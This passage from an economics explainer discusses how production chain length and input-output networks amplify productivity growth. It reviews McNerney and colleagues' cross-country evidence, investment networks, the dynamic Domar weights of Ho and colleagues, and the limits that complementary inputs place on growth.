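The loop makes no difference to GDP growth when both industries improve equally, but it does when only the materials industry improves. Even then, the Domar weights alone are enough to calculate growth.

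A more serious objection is that chain length depends on where one producer ends and the next begins. A cheesemaker might have a dairy and a cellar. Workers in the dairy make young cheese, which ripens in the cellar with almost no further work, although some goes mouldy. Each year the dairy makes 1% more young cheese per hour of work, and the cellar loses less to mould, so it gets 1% more ripe cheese from each kilogram of young cheese. Households spend 100 on ripe cheese.

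If the dairy and the cellar are one producer, it buys only labour, so its chain length is 1. Its productivity grows by 1.01 × 1.01 − 1, or about 2% a year, and so does GDP. Now suppose the owner sells the cellar, and the new owner buys young cheese from the dairy for 100. Gross output doubles to 200, and chain length doubles to 2. Each producer's productivity grows by 1% a year, so average productivity growth halves. GDP still grows by about 2% a year, because the cheese and the work that goes into it are the same as before.

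The split has a smaller effect if the cellar also employs workers. If wages are half of the cellar's costs, chain length rises from 1 to 1.5, and measured productivity growth falls from 1.5% to 1%. In either case, the longer chain does not add to growth.

Syrquin (1987), in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, concluded for a similar reason that the magnifying effect of trade between industries is "more illusory than real". Aggregate productivity growth can be a weighted sum or a weighted average of industry rates, depending on how statisticians measure those rates. One measure in the OECD manual, sectoral output, leaves out sales within the group of producers being studied. For an entire economy without imported inputs, sectoral output equals final output, so the ratio of output to GDP is 1 and there is no multiplier.

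This argument is correct in that the multiplier adds no growth beyond what the improvements themselves produce. But anyone who knows only how fast individual producers improve still needs the multiplier to convert those rates into growth for the whole economy.

Recording what each industry buys from itself solves part of the measurement problem, because the average multiplier then no longer depends on how finely a table divides the economy into industries. Suppose a statistician merges the dairy and the cellar into one cheese industry but still records the young cheese as a sale from the industry to itself. The industry then sells 200 and buys 100 of its own output. Its multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and its average productivity growth is 1%, as it was for the two separate producers. McNerney and colleagues tested this in the 2018 version of their paper by merging the 427 industries in the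 2002 US table step by step into 308, 205, 78, 24, 10 and finally one. The average multiplier changed little over a wide range of these groupings, even though the United States trades with other countries.

This solves the problem of grouping industries, but statisticians still have to decide what counts as a sale. If the young cheese moves from one room of a plant to the next, it usually does not appear in the accounts. Fally therefore interprets chain length as the number of plants that work on a product one after another, each weighted by the value it adds. A plant's supplier counts as a separate stage even if both belong to the same firm or industry. Counting firms instead of plants would probably give similar results for the United States, because shipments between plants of the same firm are only a small share of all shipments. But a country in which large plants do most of the work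 themselves would appear to have short chains, whatever its technology.

The effect of a shorter production chain on growth depends on why the chain shortened. Fally found that the average number of production stages in the United States was below two and had fallen by more than 10% over about 50 years. If average productivity growth stayed constant, a 10% fall would reduce economic growth from 3% to 2.7%. But if the chain had shortened only because plants started making more of their own inputs, each plant's measured productivity growth would have risen to compensate. Fally attributes an important part of the decline to a shift of value added towards industries closer to final buyers. That shift changes what the economy produces, so plants making more of their own inputs cannot be the whole explanation.

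### What the network adds

The network's effect is clearest in individual prices. In the two economies compared above, materials get cheaper at different rates, and the ratio of gross output to GDP cannot explain why. According to the price equation, if industries' productivity growth is unrelated to their position in the network, an industry's price should fall faster by the average rate of productivity growth for each additional step in its chain. McNerney and colleagues estimated this average at 1.0% a year across 1,400 industries. Prices actually fell 1.6% a year faster for each additional step, because industries with longer chains also tended to improve faster. Chain length explained only about 13% of the variation in price changes between industries, but in 34 of 35 types of industry, prices fell faster in countries where that industry had longer chains.

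Wage growth may explain part of this pattern. The study measures prices relative to each country's wages, so prices tend to fall quickly in every industry when a country's wages grow rapidly. If such countries also have long chains for unrelated reasons, chain length will appear to explain more than it does. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for the price equation than the number of industries suggests.

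The network also helps identify when sales alone are not enough. Networks with the same sales can respond differently to large changes, and when prices include markups or taxes, sales can give the wrong weights even for small changes. Ho and colleagues show that sales are also a poor guide to effects that build up over several years through investment. The approximation may be adequate for gradual growth, since McNerney and colleagues found that changing spending shares had only modest effects over the 14 years they studied.

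Whether longer chains speed up growth depends on what happens to productivity growth as they lengthen. When the cheesemaker sold the cellar, measured productivity growth halved, which cancelled out the effect of the longer chain. Suppose a farm spends all its money on labour and improves by 1% a year, so its crops get 1% cheaper relative to wages each year. It then changes its methods and spends half its budget on fertiliser, whose producer buys only labour and also improves by 1% a year. If the farm keeps improving at the same rate, its crops now get 1.5% cheaper each year, because it has replaced some of its labour, which never gets cheaper relative to wages, with an input that does. Here the longer chain reflects a real change in how the farm produces food, so growth is faster.

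## Whether longer production chains go with faster growth: the cross-country evidence

The farm kept improving at the same rate after it switched to fertiliser, but real producers may not. If they improve more slowly as their chains lengthen, countries with longer chains won't necessarily grow faster.

James McNerney, Charles Savoie, Francesco Caravelli, Vasco Carvalho and Doyne Farmer tested whether longer production chains go with faster growth in the 40 countries of the World Input-Output Database. Their paper, *How production networks amplify economic growth*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2022. Their main tests compared chain lengths in 1995 with price changes and growth between 1995 and 2009. They stopped in 2009 because many countries had no labour income figures for the next two years. Growth after 1995 cannot have caused the chain lengths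 of 1995, although earlier growth may have.

### Chain length and prices

Prices fell 1.6% a year faster for each additional step in an industry's chain, compared with the predicted 1.0%. To estimate this, McNerney and colleagues sorted the 1,400 industries by chain length into groups of about 45, averaged the price changes in each group and fitted a line to the averages. Chain length explained 75% of the variation between groups but only about 13% of the variation between individual industries, because averaging removes most of the differences specific to one industry.

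The slope is steeper than predicted because industries with longer chains tend to have faster productivity growth, though the correlation is only 0.11. Productivity growth differs by several percentage points between industries, so even a weak tendency can add a few tenths of a point for each step. Some of the extra improvement also passes to buyers and lowers their prices too. The price equation takes productivity growth as given, so it neither explains this tendency nor conflicts with it.

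To see whether the tendency explained the whole pattern, McNerney and colleagues randomly reassigned productivity growth rates among industries and used the price equation to calculate the resulting prices. In a typical shuffle, the correlation between chain length and price change weakened from −0.35 to −0.22, still highly significant. But when average productivity growth is positive, the price equation makes prices fall faster in longer chains under almost any random assignment. The shuffle therefore shows how much of the pattern the equation can produce by itself, but doesn't test whether real prices follow the equation.

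Industries with longer chains tend to have faster-falling prices even when compared with the same industry in other countries, so chain length does more than distinguish manufacturing, where prices fall quickly, from services. McNerney and colleagues compared Chinese rubber makers with German ones, for example. They measured how far each industry's chain length and price change lay from the average for that type of industry, in standard deviations, and found a correlation of −0.39. In a separate regression, classifying industries as agriculture, manufacturing or services explained 3.0% of the variation in price changes. Chain length alone explained 12.5%, and the two together explained 13.1%.

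Comparing the same industry across countries removes differences between industries but not differences between countries. The individual regressions in the 2018 version suggest that these remaining differences affect the results. The relationship between chain length and price falls was statistically significant in 23 of the 35 types of industry, but most of the slopes are steeper than the price equation alone can explain. The median slope is about 2.1% a year per step, twice the predicted 1.0%, and in machinery and wood products the slope exceeds 4%. A likely reason is fast wage growth in countries with long chains, such as China. Long chains may have contributed to that wage growth, so the steep slopes do not refute the theory, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the network from other causes of rising wages.

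### Why the prediction improves over longer periods

Industries with the same chain length can have very different price changes in any one year. McNerney and colleagues derived how wide this spread should be. If σ_d is the spread of industries' own productivity growth, σ_h that of the improvements they inherit (per step beyond the first) and ρ the correlation between an industry's own and inherited improvements, then the average price change over T years has a standard deviation of about

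(1/√T) × [σ_d + ρσ_h(𝓛 − 1)],

leaving out a small term in (𝓛 − 1)². In the data, σ_h is about a quarter of σ_d and ρ is about 0.5, so each additional step widens the spread by roughly an eighth of σ_d.

According to the formula, the spread should halve when the period lengthens from one year to four. Data for periods of one, two, four and eight years fit this prediction well. An industry's good and bad years partly cancel, while the effect of its chain length continues in the same direction. The expected price change is therefore closer to the actual one over longer periods.

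This result is little evidence about networks in particular, because the average of any independent yearly fluctuations shrinks in the same way. But it does show that differences in productivity growth between industries were largely temporary. If the same industries had always improved much faster than the rest, the spread would have stopped shrinking at some point.

The prediction that longer chains have a wider spread is more specific to the theory. The data fit this prediction, but productivity growth was also more variable in long-chain industries, which the theory does not predict. This extra variability accounts for roughly 60% of the increase in spread with chain length, so the network explains less than half.

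### Chain length and the growth of countries

The theory predicts that a country's growth equals average productivity growth times average chain length, g = γ̃ × 𝓛̄. McNerney and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between a country's average chain length in 1995 and its growth in real GDP per hour of work from 1995 to 2009, so chain length accounts for about 28% of the variation in growth. The correlation was 0.52 when they left out the years after 2005 to avoid the financial crisis, and 0.48 when they set all trade in intermediate goods between countries to zero.

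Chain length also changed very little over the 14 years. In a typical country, its standard deviation was about 4% of its average, compared with 140% for growth and 230% for average productivity growth. A forecaster can therefore expect today's chain length to be similar in ten years, but can't expect the same of productivity growth. Consistent with this, chain length in the study was about as closely correlated with growth in later years as with growth in the years when it was measured.

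The table applies the formula to six countries, using averages for 1995 to 2009 from the 2018 version. Growth here is per head of population, so it differs somewhat from growth per hour.

| Country | Chain length | Productivity growth (% a year) | Product of the two (%) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.26 | 1.74 | 7.4 | 8.65 |
| Slovakia | 3.93 | 2.46 | 9.7 | 4.25 |
| Mexico | 3.19 | −0.41 | −1.3 | 1.16 |
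| India | 2.78 | 1.83 | 5.1 | 4.91 |
| Germany | 2.53 | 0.31 | 0.8 | 1.01 |
| United States | 2.52 | 0.73 | 1.8 | 1.48 |

India had shorter chains than Mexico but grew more than four times as fast. The formula is close for some countries but far off for Slovakia, partly because it is exact only for an economy without foreign trade. Slovak chains run through many foreign plants, but the productivity figure covers only Slovak industries.

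Across all 40 countries, chain length ranged from 2.33 in Cyprus to 4.26 in China, a ratio of 1.8. Growth per head ranged from 0.37% a year in Japan to 8.65% in China, a ratio of 23. Even if the formula were exactly right, differences in chain length could explain only a small part of such gaps in growth, and differences in productivity growth would have to explain the rest.

Chain length was also correlated with average productivity growth (0.45). Longer chains in these countries therefore did not come with slower improvement at each step, which was the concern in the cheesemaker example. But this means the correlation between chain length and growth has two sources, and the theory explains only the part due to chain length. In the averages from the same country table, each additional step of chain length goes with about 2.7 percentage points of extra growth. If all countries had the average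 productivity growth of 0.93% a year, the formula would predict 0.93 points of extra growth per step. Roughly two thirds of the observed relationship therefore comes from something other than chain length.

### Forecasts, and what chain length may have done for China

McNerney and colleagues tested how well chain length forecasts a country's growth. They multiplied each country's chain length in a starting year by the same rate of productivity growth for every country, the average across all countries in the data up to that year. With a rate of 0.9%, for example, the forecast would be growth of 2.25% a year for a country with a chain length of 2.5 and 3.6% for one with a chain length of 4. The forecasts started from 1995, 1997 and 2000, and the typical error fell as the forecast period grew longer.

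Errors would probably also fall over longer periods for a forecast that ignored chain length, because a country's average growth over ten years fluctuates less than its growth in one. The study shows that its forecasts improve over longer periods, but not how much chain length contributes to them, because it doesn't compare them with forecasts that give every country the same growth rate or extend each country's past growth. The data also begin in 1995, so there were almost no earlier productivity figures for the forecasts from that year.

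China's figures suggest how large the effect could be. Its average chain length rose from 3.8 in 1995 to 5 in 2009. McNerney and colleagues calculate that without this rise, growth at the end of the period would have been about a quarter lower (3.8/5 = 0.76). They also calculate that if China had had the American chain length of about 2.5 instead of its own mid-period value of about 4.4, its growth would have been 57% of what it was. That would have reduced the 8.65% in the table to a little under 5% a year.

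Both calculations assume that Chinese producers would have improved just as fast with shorter chains. That is reasonable if the chains were shorter because of a different mix of products or less use of purchased inputs, but not if they were shorter because the same work was done in fewer plants, as when the cheesemaker owned both the dairy and the cellar. The calculations also use the full measured difference between the two countries, although some of it comes from how each country divides income between workers and owners.

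### Counting only wages as payments to households

Leaving income from capital out of costs, as McNerney and colleagues do, can lengthen measured chains considerably.

Suppose that every industry spends half of its costs on intermediate goods, a third on labour and a sixth on capital. If capital owners count as households, the chain length is 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2. If capital is left out of costs, intermediate goods make up (1/2)/(5/6) = 3/5 of the remainder, and the chain length is 1/(1 − 3/5) = 2.5, although production is the same.

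Each method makes an assumption about the cost of capital. Counting owners as households assumes that this cost rises in line with wages, which is doubtful because machines get cheaper relative to wages as their makers improve. Leaving capital out amounts to assuming that its cost changes at the average rate of the industry's other inputs, including labour, which may be closer to the truth but is still a guess.

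The wages-only measure complicates comparisons between countries because it depends on how income is divided between workers and owners. Suppose that industries in another country also spend half of their costs on intermediate goods, but that workers and owners each receive a quarter. The wages-only chain length is then 3 instead of 2.5, even though the two countries depend equally on purchased inputs. McNerney and colleagues attribute China's longer chains to the smaller share of spending that goes to households there. In the 2018 version of their paper, the correlation between chain length and labour's share of GDP across the 40 countries is −0.49. Where workers receive a smaller share of GDP, owners receive a larger share and may invest part of it. Measured chain length could therefore predict growth partly because it reflects high profits.

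McNerney and colleagues found qualitatively similar results when they counted all value added as payments to households, but they do not give a growth correlation for that measure. In the 2018 version of the paper, they say their main results count all value added, while in the final version they say the main results count only labour income. Both versions put the American chain length at about 2.5, so at least one of these descriptions must be wrong. The labour-only description fits better, because the ratio of US gross output to GDP is only about 1.72.

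### Comparison with other explanations of growth

The 2018 version also compares chain length with 14 variables that economists commonly use to explain growth, some of which are in the table. The first column of figures shows how much of the variation in growth between countries each variable explains by itself, using averages for 1995 to 2009.

| Variable | Variation in growth explained | Correlation with chain length |
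|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth × chain length | 60% | 0.60 |
| Productivity growth | 57% | 0.45 |
| Gross capital formation (investment) | 48% | 0.61 |
| Chain length | 37% | 1 |
| Urban population | 36% | −0.39 |
| Health expenditure | 36% | −0.55 |
| Savings rate | 12% | 0.32 |
| GDP per head in 1995 (logarithm) | 7% | −0.22 |

Chain length explains growth better than most of the usual variables but less well than investment. The product of productivity growth and chain length, which the formula uses, explains only slightly more than productivity growth alone. Its high score is also weaker evidence than it seems. McNerney and colleagues infer productivity growth from prices, so in a closed economy the product is another measure of growth. The two should therefore be closely correlated whether or not chain length has any effect.

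Regressions with several variables gave mixed results. Chain length remained statistically significant alongside starting income, the savings rate, depreciation, population growth and the level of productivity, and including it raised the share of variation explained from 52% to 61%. With all 14 variables included, chain length was no longer significant, and the regression explained 75% of the variation with or without it. McNerney and colleagues say this is unsurprising with only 40 countries. They also note that economists have raised many objections to growth regressions in general, and they regard the predictions about prices as their main evidence.

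### Does chain length cause growth?

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not strictly identify chain length as a cause of growth, but they give four reasons for interpreting the relationship as causal. In standard models of production networks, longer chains raise growth through a clear mechanism. The growth prediction follows from adding up price effects that they documented separately. Their forecasts have no parameters that they could adjust to fit the outcome. And the data match both the direction of the predicted relationship and its form, in which growth is proportional to chain length.

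The mechanism is the most persuasive of these reasons, but it does not show whether a country that lengthened its production chains would keep the same productivity growth.

The price evidence is less independent than the second reason implies. The 1.0% used to calculate the predicted slope comes from the same price changes that it is meant to predict. The predicted line will therefore almost certainly pass close to the average price change, so only its slope is a real test.

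The theory has no adjustable parameters, so accurate predictions would count in its favour. It predicted the direction of both relationships correctly, but the measured slope was 1.6 instead of 1.0 for prices and about 2.7 instead of 0.93 for countries. Factors outside the theory may explain both gaps, in which case the data do not contradict it, but they do not confirm the predicted size of the effect either. The 40 countries are also too few, and their data too scattered, to show clearly whether growth is proportional to chain length or only tends to increase with it.

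Investment could cause both long chains and fast growth. McNerney and colleagues suggest this to explain why countries with longer chains had faster productivity growth. A factory that buys new machines may need fewer workers for each tonne of material, which lengthens its chain, and the machines may also embody better technology. Investment also raises average chain length mechanically, because the average weights each good by its share of final sales, which include investment goods. Machinery and construction have average chain lengths of 3.37 and 3.19, compared with 2.29 for health and 1.75 for education. A country that builds many factories would appear to have long chains even if every industry's suppliers stayed the same.

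Catch-up growth could also explain the link between chain length and growth. Poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere, and several of the poorer countries in the data, including China and Slovakia, had large manufacturing sectors and therefore long chains. In the paper's country table, the logarithm of GDP per head in 1995 explains about 55% of the differences in growth per head. Yet in the 2018 version, starting income explained only 7% of the differences in growth, which would count against catch-up. That figure is for growth per hour of work, but the different measure is unlikely to account for so large a gap. The regression behind the 7% figure may have used income figures that were not comparable between countries. If so, the regressions with several variables did not properly allow for catch-up either.

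Among the 39 countries in the country table with income figures, an additional step of chain length goes with growth 2.7 percentage points faster. Controlling for starting income reduces the estimate to about 1.3 points, and leaving out China as well reduces it to 0.8. Both of these lower estimates have a standard error of about 0.6. They are much closer to the 0.93 points that the formula predicts, which is modest support for the theory. But without China, the data are also consistent with no effect, and the regression does not control for investment.

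Data from more countries and years would help, but there appears to be no published replication of the growth result and no test of it on years after 2009. A stronger test would follow countries over time and check whether growth sped up after their chains lengthened. This would control for permanent differences between countries, though an investment boom could still lengthen chains and speed up growth at the same time. The test would also take a long time, because chain length is stable, which makes it useful for forecasting but leaves few large changes to study. China's chains grew by about a third in 14 years, but in most countries chain length hardly changed.

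## Capital goods and the delayed effects of improvement

The input coefficients cover the bakery's flour but not its oven, which counts as investment. When improvements by oven makers make ovens cheaper relative to wages, the bakery can buy more or better ones and produce more bread per baker. Improvements therefore also spread through machines, buildings and software, but more slowly, because firms replace and add to their equipment over many years.

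### The balanced-growth multiplier

Take an economy with a single good, which people can eat, use up in production or install as a machine. If k is the growth rate of the stock of machines and s_K is capital's share of costs, output grows at the rate

q = γ + s_M·m + s_K·k + s_L·l.

If hours of work and the number of machines stay the same, the multiplier is 1/(1 − s_M), as in the corn example. But people usually invest part of any extra output. If they always invest the same share, the stock of machines eventually grows as fast as output, which economists call balanced growth. Then m and k both equal q, and with constant hours the growth rate is

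g = γ / (1 − s_M − s_K).

Suppose that half of all costs go on intermediate goods, a sixth on capital and a third on labour. The multiplier is then 1/(1 − 1/2 − 1/6) = 3, compared with 2 when the number of machines is fixed. If productivity grows by 1% a year, the economy grows by 3%. The wages-only chain length for the same cost shares is 2.5, which is between the two multipliers.

Growth accounting credits the growth from the additional machines to capital, so it would attribute only 2 of these 3 percentage points to productivity. The remaining percentage point is capital's share of GDP, one third, times capital's growth rate of 3% a year. Ho and colleagues trace this argument to Hulten, who argued in 1979 that yearly accounting understates productivity's contribution to growth. His 1978 theorem still holds for any one year, when the capital stock is given.

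The extra growth can take decades to arrive. Suppose productivity in this economy rises once by 1%, machines wear out at 6% a year, and people invest a constant share of output. Output rises by 2% immediately and is eventually 3% above its original level, but it takes about 17 years to gain half of the additional 1%.

### Who supplies capital goods to whom

The investment network shows which industries supply the capital goods that other industries use. It differs greatly from the network of intermediate goods. In the United States, construction firms supply 77% of the capital goods that the real estate industry buys, but Ho and colleagues found that these firms supply hardly any intermediate goods to most industries. Wholesalers and retailers account for up to 18% of goods producers' spending on intermediate goods but matter much less for investment. Hotels and restaurants supply little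 in either network.

Investment networks are harder to measure than input-output tables. National accounts usually show how much an economy invests in computers, but not which industries buy them. Casal and Caunedo (2024), in *On the Investment Network and Development*, estimated these purchases for 58 countries using the jobs people do in each industry. In their example, manufacturing and services each employ 200 mechanics, but manufacturing has 100 managers and services has 300. If a manager uses three times as many computers as a mechanic, services receive 69% of the computers and manufacturing 31%. They could not link buildings to particular jobs, so they assumed that industries buy buildings in the same proportions as they buy intermediate goods from builders.

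The method reproduces the official US figures well. For other countries, it assumes that the ratio of a manager's computer use to a mechanic's is the same as in the United States, which is doubtful where computers are expensive and wages are low.

Construction is the largest supplier of capital goods at every income level. It receives about 34% of the average industry's investment spending in poor countries and 28% in rich ones, while the share of information and communications technology rises from about 3% to 12%. Casal and Caunedo also found that industries buy many of their intermediate goods from themselves but most of their capital goods from others. An improvement in capital goods is therefore more likely than one in intermediate goods to benefit other industries directly.

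### Splitting the Domar weight

Two industries with the same Domar weight raise GDP equally in the year they improve, but the later effects can differ. If restaurants become more productive, people can consume more that year, and little happens afterwards. If builders become more productive, firms get more offices and warehouses, which let people consume more in later years.

Ho and colleagues therefore split each Domar weight into two parts:

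D_i = D_i^c + D_i^x.

The impact part, D_i^c, measures how much a productivity gain in industry i raises consumption in the same year, relative to GDP. The propagation part, D_i^x, is the present value of the additional consumption in all later years. The two parts add up to the Domar weight. This result is a dynamic version of Hulten's theorem, and its proof applies the envelope argument to a plan covering many years, in which interest rates determine how much a unit of later consumption is worth today.

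Like the one-year version, the proof requires efficient production and constant returns to scale, but not that households choose well. It also assumes a fixed total amount of labour and people who know how productivity will develop, and it treats the improvement as temporary, so that productivity later returns to its old path. Once the improvement has ended, GDP can differ from its old path only because the economy has more capital:

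change in GDP = (capital's share of income) × (change in capital services),

where both changes are percentages and capital services are the work that the stock of capital does in a year.

Calculating the size of each part requires more than sales data, so Ho and colleagues used a model of eleven US private industries with data for 1947 to 2024. They included both networks in the model and assumed that producers and households spend fixed shares of their budgets on each good.

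| Industry | Domar weight | Impact part | Propagation part | Propagation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.135 | 0.009 | 0.126 | 93% |
| Durable goods | 0.386 | 0.119 | 0.267 | 69% |
| Professional and business services | 0.149 | 0.064 | 0.085 | 57% |
| Wholesale and retail | 0.279 | 0.200 | 0.079 | 28% |
| Nondurable goods | 0.274 | 0.220 | 0.054 | 20% |
| Food and accommodation | 0.102 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 11% |
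| Education and health | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.002 | 2% |

Construction has a similar Domar weight to food and accommodation, but propagation makes up 93% of construction's weight, while impact makes up about 90% of the weight of food and accommodation. In the model, a lasting 1% improvement in construction raises GDP by 0.135% in the first year and by a further 0.11% in the second. The same improvement in food and accommodation raises GDP by 0.10% in the first year and adds almost nothing after that.

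How much an improvement adds in the second year depends on the industries that invest. Each counts in proportion to its Domar weight, capital's share of its costs, how quickly it adjusts its capital stock, and how much of its investment spending goes, directly or through suppliers, to the improving industry's goods. When Construction improves, real estate matters most, because real estate buys so many buildings and capital earns 94% of its value added. When Ho and colleagues lowered real estate's capital share to 14%, the effect of an improvement in Construction on GDP roughly halved.

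Capital adjusts much faster in this model than in the one-good example, where half of the delayed gain took 17 years to arrive. Ho and colleagues set the speed of adjustment to make effects in the model last about as long as those they found in US data, so the model does not independently predict how quickly the gains arrive.

### Checking the delay against US data

The evidence on timing comes from local projections, which use a separate regression for each number of years ahead. Ho and colleagues related US GDP growth in a given year, and one, two and three years later, to an industry's productivity growth in the given year. They controlled for GDP growth and the industry's productivity growth in the two previous years.

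GDP growth responded more strongly to productivity growth in construction one and two years later than in the same year. The response to productivity growth in wholesale and retail was larger at first but faded sooner. For food and accommodation, finance, and information, the response was statistically indistinguishable from zero starting the following year. Across all industries, Domar weights predicted the effect on GDP less well as more years passed.

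These estimates measure the effect of productivity only if nothing else moves both productivity and later GDP, which is a strong assumption for Construction. A fall in interest rates, for example, may lead builders to use their crews and equipment more fully, raising their measured productivity, and may also cause the rest of the economy to expand a year later. Productivity growth in Construction also tends to persist from one year to the next (correlation 0.45), so part of the later response may reflect further improvement.

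A more direct test is whether capital services grow after an industry improves. After an improvement in Construction, capital services barely changed in the same year and then rose steadily. They grew fastest one to two years after improvements in durable and nondurable goods. In every industry, GDP growth tended to be higher in the years when capital services responded more strongly, as the theory predicts. But GDP responded more to improvements in Construction than the model could explain, and Ho and colleagues suggest that other delays, such as the time it takes to complete a building, may contribute.

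Improvements in services had a larger effect on GDP at first than improvements in goods industries. Within three years, the cumulative effect of goods industries was larger in both the data and the model, although these industries produce only about a third of GDP. The initial gap in the model was small because goods industries also sell a great deal to other producers, which brings their total Domar weight to 0.89, compared with 0.95 for services including wholesale and retail.

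The same method can compare price increases by treating each as a loss of productivity. According to the model, the rise in average US tariffs from 2.6% to 13% between January 2025 and January 2026 lowered GDP growth by 0.57 percentage points at first and by 0.61 points a year later, because tariffs made capital goods and the inputs used to make them more expensive. A rise of more than 50% in the price of imported crude oil lowered growth by 0.31 points at first but by only 0.07 points a year later.

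### Industry trends and the long decline in US growth

The US private economy, adjusted for the business cycle, grew by 4.2% a year between 1950 and 1966 but by only 1.8% a year between 2001 and 2018. In *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends*, Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2022) asked which industries caused this decline. For each of 16 industries, they isolated movements in productivity and hours worked that lasted more than 17 years, and separated the part common to all industries from the part specific to that industry. They then calculated the effect on GDP growth using a balanced-growth multiplier for each industry, which takes both networks into account.

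Developments specific to individual industries explained about three quarters of the long-run changes in GDP growth. Construction lowered trend growth by about 1 percentage point between 1950 and 1980, and durable goods lowered it by almost 2 points between 2000 and 2018. Part of the decline from durable goods reversed their contribution to faster growth in the 1990s, so the two figures can't simply be added to account for the total decline of nearly 3 points. No industry made a steady and significant contribution to faster growth over the whole period.

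The multipliers account for much of the effect of durable goods. The industry produces about 13% of value added, and its trend productivity growth, measured on value added, fell by more than 5 percentage points after 2000. A 5-point fall weighted by value added alone would lower GDP growth by about 0.7 points. But durable goods include most machinery and vehicles, and Foerster and colleagues estimate that the industry's influence on long-run growth is about three times its share of the economy, which brings the effect to about 2 points.

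This calculation assumes that capital has fully adjusted. If adjustment takes decades, a slowdown that began around 2000 would not have had its full effect by 2018, so the figure of almost 2 points may be too high for that date. The trends are also uncertain, because 69 years of data contain only eight independent observations of movements this slow. Foerster and colleagues' 2019 draft attributed close to 60% of the decline to construction, nondurable goods, and professional and business services, and did not include durable goods among the main causes. The finding that a few industries matter a great deal is therefore more reliable than the exact contribution of each.

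Measured productivity in Construction fell an average of 0.2% a year between 1950 and 2018. Foerster and colleagues note that such declines may partly reflect errors in measuring output, although land and regulation may also have held builders back. If statisticians missed more of the improvement in buildings in later decades than in earlier ones, Construction contributed less to the slowdown than these figures suggest.

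### Long-run effects on consumption and income

If capital goods are also produced inputs, a long-run calculation can treat them much like intermediate goods. Baqaee and Malmberg (2025), in *Long-Run Comparative Statics*, show how to do this. Along a balanced-growth path, an economy must invest g + δ for each unit of capital, where δ is the rate at which capital wears out, to replace what is lost and keep up with growth. The users of that capital pay r + δ, where r is the owners' rate of return. Capital therefore behaves like an intermediate good that its producer sells at a markup of

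(r + δ)/(g + δ),

which equals capital income divided by investment. With a return of 6%, wear of 6% and growth of 2%, the markup is 12/8 = 1.5. It does not have to come from a lack of competition, because owners also require a return for waiting.

When the markup is 1, a long-run version of Hulten's theorem holds, in which the effect of an industry's improvement on consumption equals the industry's sales divided by total consumption. In the one-good example, wages are a third of gross output and capital income is a sixth. With a markup of 1, owners reinvest all their income, so consumption equals wages and sales are three times consumption, which matches the balanced-growth multiplier. With a markup of 1.5, owners reinvest two thirds of their income and consume the rest. Sales are then about 2.6 times consumption, but a 1% improvement still raises long-run consumption by 3%. The sales ratio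 therefore understates the long-run effect, especially for industries that supply capital goods.

In Baqaee and Malmberg's model of the world economy, improvements in industries that produce capital goods raise long-run consumption by much more than those industries' sales shares imply. Construction sales equal 15.4% of world consumption, and a 1% improvement there raises long-run consumption by about 0.41%. For machinery, sales equal 5.4% of world consumption and the effect is about 0.14%. Capital adjustment can also enlarge losses. *Long-Run Effects of Trade Wars* (Baqaee and Malmberg, 2025) finds that recent US tariffs could lower long-run American consumption by 2.6% when the capital stock adjusts, compared with 0.6% when it is fixed.

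Investment networks may also help explain why some countries are much richer than others. Casal and Caunedo attribute 33% of the differences in income per head to these networks, while a standard calculation attributes only 13% to capital. Their figure is the average of two experiments with their model. Keeping only the investment links reproduced 35% of the variation in income, and removing those links while keeping the intermediate goods reduced the variation by 31%. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and removing imported capital goods from the model lowered average income by 44%. In a separate model, *Construction productivity and global inequality* finds that closing the gaps in construction productivity between countries would reduce the income gap between rich and poor countries by 45%.

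Casal and Caunedo chose productivity levels that make their model match each country's income exactly, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. Their 33% figure measures how much investment links matter if the model is correct. The model also assumes that industries spend fixed shares of their budgets on each input, which rules out one scarce input holding back all the others.

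## Inputs that cannot replace one another

A bakery with twice as much flour but the same ovens cannot bake twice as much bread. Economists measure how readily buyers replace one input with another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If flour gets 1% cheaper relative to oven time, the bakery raises its ratio of flour to oven time by σ percent. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, each input's share of spending stays the same. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and the cheaper one takes a growing share of spending. Below 1 they are complements, and flour's share falls because the ratio of flour to oven time rises by less than 1%. At σ = 0 the bakery uses flour and oven time in fixed proportions, whatever their prices.

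When an industry's good complements other inputs, an improvement lowers the industry's Domar weight, so the next improvement of the same size adds less to GDP. Applying Hulten's theorem with the old weight overstates the gain from a large improvement and understates the damage from a large setback.

### When one input becomes cheap

Suppose an economy makes its final good from two inputs, each produced by labour alone and each accounting for half of costs. If σ is the same at all prices, the price of the final good relative to wages is

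p = (½ p₁^(1−σ) + ½ p₂^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)),

with both input prices starting at 1. For σ = 0.5 this becomes p = (½√p₁ + ½√p₂)².

If productivity doubles in the first industry, p₁ halves and the final good's price falls to 0.73, so output rises by 37%, compared with 41% at σ = 1. The difference is small because the first input's share of costs falls only from 50% to 41%, but it becomes much larger as the first industry keeps improving. Even if the first input becomes free, p falls no lower than ¼, so output can at most quadruple. The second input has then become a weak link, meaning an input that others replace poorly and that limits output however plentiful the others are.

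Output quadruples only if the workers who used to make the first input move to the second. The economy produces 1/(½/x₁ + ½/x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two inputs, and this approaches 2x₂ as x₁ grows without limit. If the workers stay where they are, x₂ remains at 1 and output doubles. If they move, x₂ rises to 2 and output quadruples.

| Productivity in the first industry | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 0.5, workers move | Output at σ = 0.5, workers stay |
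|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| Sixteen times | 4 | 2.56 | 1.88 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 4 | 2 |

The ceiling is lower for inputs that make up less of costs. If the improving input starts with a cost share s and workers can move, output can grow by at most a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5, an input that accounts for 10% of costs can raise output by no more than 23%, or 11% if workers can't move.

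### The second-order effect

Baqaee and Farhi extended Hulten's theorem to larger changes by adding a second term. If industry i's productivity changes from 1 to A_i, then

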